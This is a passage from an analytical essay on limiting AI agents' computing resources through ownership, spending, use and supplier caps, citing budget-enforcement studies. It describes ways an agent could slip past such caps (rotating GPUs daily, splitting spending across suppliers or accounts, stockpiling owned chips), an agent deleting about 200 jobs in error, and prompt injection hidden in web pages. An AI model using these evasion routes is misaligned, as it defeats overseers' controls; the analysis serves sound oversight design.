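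The restrictions also left the United States with more power over rented chips than over smuggled ones. BIS could give data centres in Malaysia 90 days to get a licence or stop serving Chinese tenants, but it has no such power over a server already in Shenzhen. This is the best real example of the earlier argument that forcing an agent to rent makes the agent easier to stop. The power was useful only because BIS could influence the data centres' owners, who need to keep buying American chips.

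In broadcasting and spectrum, the regulator found a workable way to count leases, but political disputes and lenient approvals limited its effect. These cases don't show that counting leased assets is either futile or sufficient.

### Applying these rules to AI agents

Ownership caps pushed companies into leasing, and a cap on owned GPUs would probably do the same to agents. A rule that covered only one kind of contract would encourage them to use another. The regulator would also need to know about the leases. Even television stations with public licences sometimes failed to file their agreements, and an agent's rentals would be much harder to track without reports from suppliers. BIS made suppliers responsible, which may be the most useful precedent because a few companies make most AI chips and thousands of customers rent them.

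Renting to AI agents is also very different. Oracle knows that its tenant is Tencent, but a cloud company may not know which agent is behind an account. A rule based on a tenant's headquarters or parent company can't work for an agent whose owner nobody can trace.

Agents can also lease for much shorter periods. The FCC's spectrum rule counts only leases of more than a year, so it would miss nearly everything an agent rents by the hour. A 90-day grace period makes sense for a data centre with a five-year tenant, but an agent could finish hundreds of jobs before the period ended.

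The 15% test would fail for another reason. If a regulator counted a GPU as the agent's own when the agent used it for more than 15% of the week, the thousand GPUs that the agent rented for four hours would not count, because that is only 2.4% of a week. The agent could also run on one GPU at a time all week by switching to a different one each day, since a day is 14.3% of a week. A broadcaster can't do this, because its audience would have to follow it from station to station. Switching daily would be easy for an agent that already saves its work in case a provider takes back a spot machine.

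A limit on how much computing power an agent may have at one time, whether owned or rented, would stop the largest bursts. Even a brief burst of 10,400 H100s in one data centre would be almost fourteen times BIS's threshold. But an agent could stay just below such a limit all year, or divide its work among suppliers that do not share records. To prevent that, a regulator would have to add up the agent's use across suppliers and over time.

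## Limits on spending and use instead of ownership

If a regulator has to add up an agent's use across suppliers anyway, counting what the agent owns may seem pointless. The argument for dropping the ownership cap is that only flows matter: an agent acts through the machines it uses, and it has to pay for the ones it hires. An agent that may spend *S* dollars a day can hire at most

*S*/*r*

A spending cap of *S* dollars a day buys at most *S*/*r* GPU-hours a day at a rent of *r* dollars per GPU-hour, whoever owns the machines. At an illustrative rent of $2.88, a cap of $10,000 a day buys about 3,470 GPU-hours, enough to keep about 145 GPUs running. The cap also covers wages, warehouse space and anything else the agent pays for, and it buys fewer GPU-hours if the agent's own demand pushes up the rent.

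In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested agents that rented nearly everything they used. Each agent worked on a small computer without a GPU and had $500 per benchmark to spend on remote services that train, run and test AI models. The best of the six agents, Opus 5, raised a system's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 17.67% to 50.33%. An ownership cap of zero GPUs would not have affected these agents, but the $500 budget limited how much training they could do.

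The length of the spending period matters too. A cap of $300,000 a month allows the same total as $10,000 a day, but it would let the agent rent 104,000 GPUs for an hour, if suppliers had that many, while the daily cap would allow 3,470. If the daily allowance renews at midnight, the agent can still spend two days' money within a few minutes, so a careful rule would always count spending over the previous 24 hours.

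### Machines the agent already owns

The main weakness of a spending cap is that an agent can use machines it already owns with little new spending. The illustrative GPU costs $1.63 an hour to own, but $1.13 of that is interest and depreciation, for which an agent that bought the GPU outright makes no further payments. Only the $0.50 of running costs counts toward the cap. If the agent owns *O* GPUs and each costs *e* an hour to run, the most it can use in a day is

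*S*/*r* + 24*O*(1 − *e*/*r*)

GPU-hours, provided it can afford to run them all. Each GPU it owns adds nearly 20 GPU-hours to what its money could hire.

| GPUs owned | Most GPU-hours per day under a $10,000 daily spending cap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,470 |
| 10 | 3,670 |
| 100 | 5,460 |
| 500 | 13,390 |
| 833 | 20,000 |

With 833 GPUs, the agent spends the whole $10,000 on running them and gets almost six times as much computing as an agent that has to rent. If it had paid for the electricity in advance, the cap would not limit its use of those GPUs.

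An agent can also build up its holdings while obeying the spending cap. Suppose it spends $10,000 on GPUs every day for a year and leaves them switched off. By the end of the year it owns about 122 GPUs and can use about 5,900 GPU-hours a day from then on, 70% more than the cap seemed to allow. Limiting spending isn't enough, because machines bought last year still work this year. A use cap avoids this problem by counting both owned and rented GPU-hours.

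A spending cap can do the same if it includes the rental value of owned assets, meaning what the agent would have paid to hire them. National statisticians treat housing this way when they add to national income the rent that homeowners would otherwise pay. A regulator would count each owned GPU-hour at $2.88 in place of its $0.50 running cost. If the agent hires *R* GPU-hours in a day and uses *U* on its own machines, the rule is

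*r*(*R* + *U*) ≤ *S*,

and the limit is again 3,470 GPU-hours in total, however many GPUs the agent owns.

The regulator would need a meter on the agent's machines to measure *U*. It could avoid this by also counting idle hours toward the daily cap, so that each owned GPU used up $69 of it. An inspector would then only have to count GPUs. But the agent could own no more than 144 GPUs even if it never switched them on, so this version of the spending cap would also cap ownership.

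Rental value also depends on which rental price the regulator uses. At the two H100 rental prices that EconoTimes reported in mid-October, running a hundred owned H100s all day would count as $6,576 or $8,472, leaving the agent $3,424 or $1,528 for hiring.

Imposing both caps may be simpler. An agent that may own ten GPUs and spend $10,000 a day can use at most 3,670 GPU-hours a day, only 6% more than an agent that owns nothing. The ownership cap keeps the agent from accumulating machines that would barely count toward the spending cap.

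### Dollars and GPU-hours

A cap in dollars allows more use when rents fall and less when they rise. If rents fell by a third, to $1.92, the $10,000 would buy about 5,210 GPU-hours a day instead of 3,470. In 2026, rents for newer chips mostly rose. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives Silicon Data's figures for the six months to November, when B200 rents rose by 28% for immediate rental, 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts. A fixed budget therefore bought 22% fewer B200 hours for immediate rental, but only 12% fewer on a two-year contract. A regulator that adjusted the cap for rents would have to decide which of these rents to follow.

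A cap in GPU-hours isn't affected by price changes, but a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. Such a cap is also hard to apply to an agent that buys a model's output by the token, since the agent doesn't know how many GPU-hours went into the answer. Some software tracks several physical quantities at once, such as *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents that keeps separate budgets for model calls, data read and written, and processor time. Money is the only practical unit for a single cap that covers computing along with legal advice or a courier's wages.

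Neither unit measures what the agent gets done. Ornn found that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. An agent that switched to the open model could do about five times as many tasks under the same spending cap, though perhaps not equally well. Both kinds of cap will therefore loosen as models become more efficient, unless someone keeps lowering them.

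### Caps on computation itself

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes counting the arithmetic operations AI models use. He wants to prevent superintelligence, AI so far beyond human ability that people could not control it. He would start with hard limits of 10²⁷ total operations going into any model's output and 10²⁰ operations a second while a model runs.

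An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for AI, so the rate limit equals about 100,000 H100s. The burst of 10,400 GPUs would reach only a tenth of it. Aguirre would also require operators to report models that use more than 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ a second. The rental in the opening example, about 1,000 H100s, runs at about the second threshold, so his scheme might alert a regulator to that agent without stopping it.

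Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. A chip could do a set amount of work and then stop until it received new permission, or it could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. These controls work the same way on rented and owned machines, so a regulator would not need to estimate rental values or inspect private buildings. Aguirre argues that only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, and that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version.

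He acknowledges several drawbacks. As chips get faster, the limits would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to single GPUs. Better algorithms might require lower limits or make the amount of computation a poor guide to danger. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance. A cap on individual agents would still require cloud companies to record which customer each chip worked for, because a meter only measures how much work the chip did.

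### How software enforces a budget

Most budgets for AI agents are far smaller, and software enforces them one purchase at a time. In RSIGym, a service checks the agent's remaining budget before each call, does the work and then records the cost. When the budget runs out, the agent can buy nothing more, and the platform stops any training run in progress.

Checking the balance before each call does not prevent every overrun. An agent with $1 left may start a call that turns out to cost $20, because the price of a model's answer depends on its length. Ye and Tan (2026) conclude in *Agent Contracts* that a budget can block the calls that follow an overrun but not the call that causes it.

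To prevent that, the software can reserve the most a call could cost before it begins. *Agent libOS* does this and charges the actual amount afterward, or the maximum if the outcome is unknown. But in *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) found that his standard method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so an owner whose agents spent $500 a day might have to set aside $3,000. More precise estimates nearly eliminated the excess but delayed each call by one to two seconds. The method also gives no firm guarantee for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover.

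Rented GPUs are easier to budget for because the agent knows the hourly price and can stop renting at any time. If software checks the bill every minute, an agent renting a thousand GPUs can exceed its budget by about $48.

Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source agent projects. The most expensive overrun cost a user about $2,150. He looked for projects where people had reported such problems, so his collection doesn't show how common they are. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. That is about $4,300 a day, so a cap of $10,000 a day would not have stopped them, but a limit on the total cost of the job would have.

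### Testing budgets on agents

Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract that specifies what it should produce, which tools it may use, how long it has, and how much of each resource it may consume. The agent can see how much of its budget is left and economise. A separate program adds up the agent's use after each action and halts the agent if it exceeds a limit. An agent that delegates work has to divide its budget among its helpers.

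In the main test, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The pair attempted each problem twice, once under a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

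The contract cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525, mainly because a few runs without a contract used enormous numbers of tokens. But average use under the contract was so far below the 50,000-token limit that the limit probably had little effect. The lower limit on rounds and the budget reminders are more likely causes. The agents solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without. That difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems may be too few to detect a real loss. The agents also ran on small models from 2025, and newer ones may waste fewer tokens.

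In another test, three agents researched a topic together under a shared budget. In all 50 trials, their allowances added up to no more than the total, but an agent could still exceed its own allowance. One agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 before the program halted it.

### Budgets for groups of agents

Agents that share a budget can overspend even if each checks it first. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent has $5,000 left for the month when two payments of $4,000 come up at once. If the software checks both against the balance before recording either, both go through and the agent spends $8,000. The protocol avoids this by reserving the money for one payment before it checks the other. Khan tested the same problem with several agents drawing on one budget. They overspent in all 30 trials without coordination, and in none of 30 when the software made them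 take turns.

Another solution is to split the budget. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, takes a helper's allowance out of the budget of the agent that hired it, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by giving a helper a negative allowance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly allows limits, including one on computing costs, to shrink but not grow as one agent delegates to the next. These rules would stop an agent from getting more resources by copying itself.

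Some budgets don't keep a running total. Under *AIP* (2026), a protocol for identifying agents, one agent can authorise another to spend up to 50 cents on a task, but the authorisation doesn't record what the second agent has already spent. A hundred such authorisations would permit $50 of spending, so other software has to track the total.

A group budget also fails if an agent can leave the group by changing its name. Malhotra (2026) describes in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* how his team at Anthropic prevents this. A separate program attaches an identity to everything the agent does, and every job the agent starts inherits that identity. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *AESP* that software can enforce a payment budget only if the agent cannot edit its spending record or reach the key that signs payments.

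### Free resources and divided spending

A spending cap doesn't cover resources that an agent gets without paying. Someone might lend it machines, a supplier might offer free credit, or a customer might provide computing in exchange for work. A regulator can count these resources at their rental value, as tax authorities often do with barter, or cap GPU-hours regardless of who paid. Either way, somebody has to report the use. The company that runs the machines can usually do this best, but a private donor may have no reason to tell anyone.

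A regulator can also lose track of an agent's spending when the agent divides it among accounts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, notes that payments that each obey the rules can together exceed the intended limit, especially if several cooperating agents make them. A regulator could apply the cap to the person or company behind the accounts and require suppliers and payment companies to share records, though this would be much less effective for an agent that nobody can trace.

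Some harmful actions cost almost nothing. Malhotra describes an agent that tried to clean up unused jobs on a computer cluster. An error removed the filter that selected them, and the agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of about twenty engineers. Neither a spending cap nor a use cap would have prevented this. Afterward, a neighbouring team limited how many deletions anyone could make per hour.

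In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested limits on actions as a defence against instructions that attackers hide in web pages and files for agents to read. Before a task begins, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a maximum of $200 per transfer or three emails in total. RATION also uses records of similar tasks to set thresholds for tool calls, tokens, and actions that change data or contact someone. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs. A program checks every proposed action against these limits and updates the totals after each action it allows.

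On DTap, the hardest of four sets of tests, RATION reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. The agent also completed slightly more of its users' tasks while under attack, 69.1% compared with 65.7%. On the other three sets, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

Limits on totals accounted for only part of this improvement. On one set of tests, checking individual actions against the user's request left 22.4% of attacks successful, and adding the user's limits on totals reduced that to 9.1%. On part of DTap, adding those limits reduced the success rate only from 17.2% to 14.7%. Thresholds based on past runs made no difference to attacks on that part of DTap, though they helped on the other set.

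RATION's thresholds are also less strict than a cap. When an agent is about to exceed one, the program prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 17,000 tokens would reach about 980,000 after ten warnings. This approach is reasonable for an agent that an attacker has misled, but it would not restrain an agent determined to use more. The user's explicit limits would restrain it, because the program blocks any action that violates them.

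### Limits on suppliers

Renting lets an agent use more machines than it owns, but every rented machine has an owner, so renting doesn't increase the total. If there are *N* GPUs, all users together can use at most 24*N* GPU-hours a day, and no one can get around a limit on *N* by renting from that supply.

A limit on total supply constrains users as a group but may hardly affect a particular agent, which can outbid the others if it has enough money. All renters, including hospitals and universities, pay more. If the elasticity of demand is 1, reducing the number of GPUs by 10% raises rents by about 11%, and if it is 0.5, rents rise by about 23%. The limit works only if it covers every supplier an agent can reach. Existing chips would keep working for years, so a limit on new production would take effect slowly.

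Capping what each supplier may own would not help much. If no company could own more than 100,000 GPUs, an agent renting 220,000 would need three leases instead of one. The added transaction costs would be small compared with the rent.

A rule aimed at individual agents would limit how much each supplier may rent to one customer. If the limit were 1,000 GPU-hours a day, an agent could still rent 20,000 from twenty suppliers, unless the suppliers shared records. A stricter limit for customers who cannot show who is responsible for them would work better. If that limit were 100 GPU-hours a day, an unidentified agent could rent at most 2,000 from the same twenty suppliers, while identified customers could rent as much as before. This depends on suppliers checking identities properly and on few suppliers operating outside the rule.

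### A fee on agents' transactions

In August 2026, James Broughel responded to Cowen and Pearson's proposal for agents that nobody controls by suggesting a small fee on each transaction an agent makes. The government would collect the fee from compute providers and payment companies. Broughel compares it to charging a penny per email, which would end spam without anyone having to identify it. Email has no central point for collecting the penny, but agents' purchases already pass through companies that send bills. He expects the fee to be trivial at normal volumes and prohibitive at the volumes that abuse requires.

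A fee per transaction acts like the fixed cost of hiring discussed earlier. A one-cent fee would make no difference to a short GPU rental costing $30,000, but it would add at least 10% to a payment of ten cents or less, the size of most x402 payments on Base. An agent making a million automated requests would owe $10,000 in fees, which could deter it.

A percentage charge would affect large rentals too. At 10%, it would raise the rent from $2.88 to $3.17, and an agent with an elasticity of 1 would hire about 9% less. But agents could avoid the charge by buying machines instead, so a regulator might also need an ownership cap. Broughel accepts that the burden of such rules falls on those who comply and that some agents would evade them, but he thinks a rule should be judged by whether it improves behaviour at the margin.

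### What limits cost useful work

When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget in RSIGym from $500 to $1,000, results improved in three of four cases. In those cases the smaller budget seems to have had a positive shadow price, meaning that more money would have bought better research. Ye and Tan found a similar tradeoff on logic puzzles. Agents solved 70% of the puzzles with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, they solved 86% but used 75% more tokens.

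An agent can reduce the loss by spending a limited budget more carefully. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses the shadow price of a token, which is the value of having one more token to spend. While plenty of the budget remains, the shadow price is close to zero and the agent can explore several lines of reasoning. As the budget runs down, the shadow price rises and the controller pushes the agent toward shorter reasoning and quicker action.

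The type of cap also affects which useful work it hinders. An ownership cap mostly hurts agents with steady work, while a daily use cap is worse for an agent with one large job a month. Under a cap of 3,470 GPU-hours a day, a job that needs 10,400 takes three days, even if the agent uses nothing for the rest of the month. A monthly cap would let the agent finish sooner, but it would also permit the same burst of use for a harmful purpose.

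People can approve exceptions instead of raising the limit for everyone. In the example from *Provable Authority*, the agent asks a manager to approve a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, far more than it may spend on its own. Her approval covers only that payment and leaves the agent's ordinary limits unchanged.
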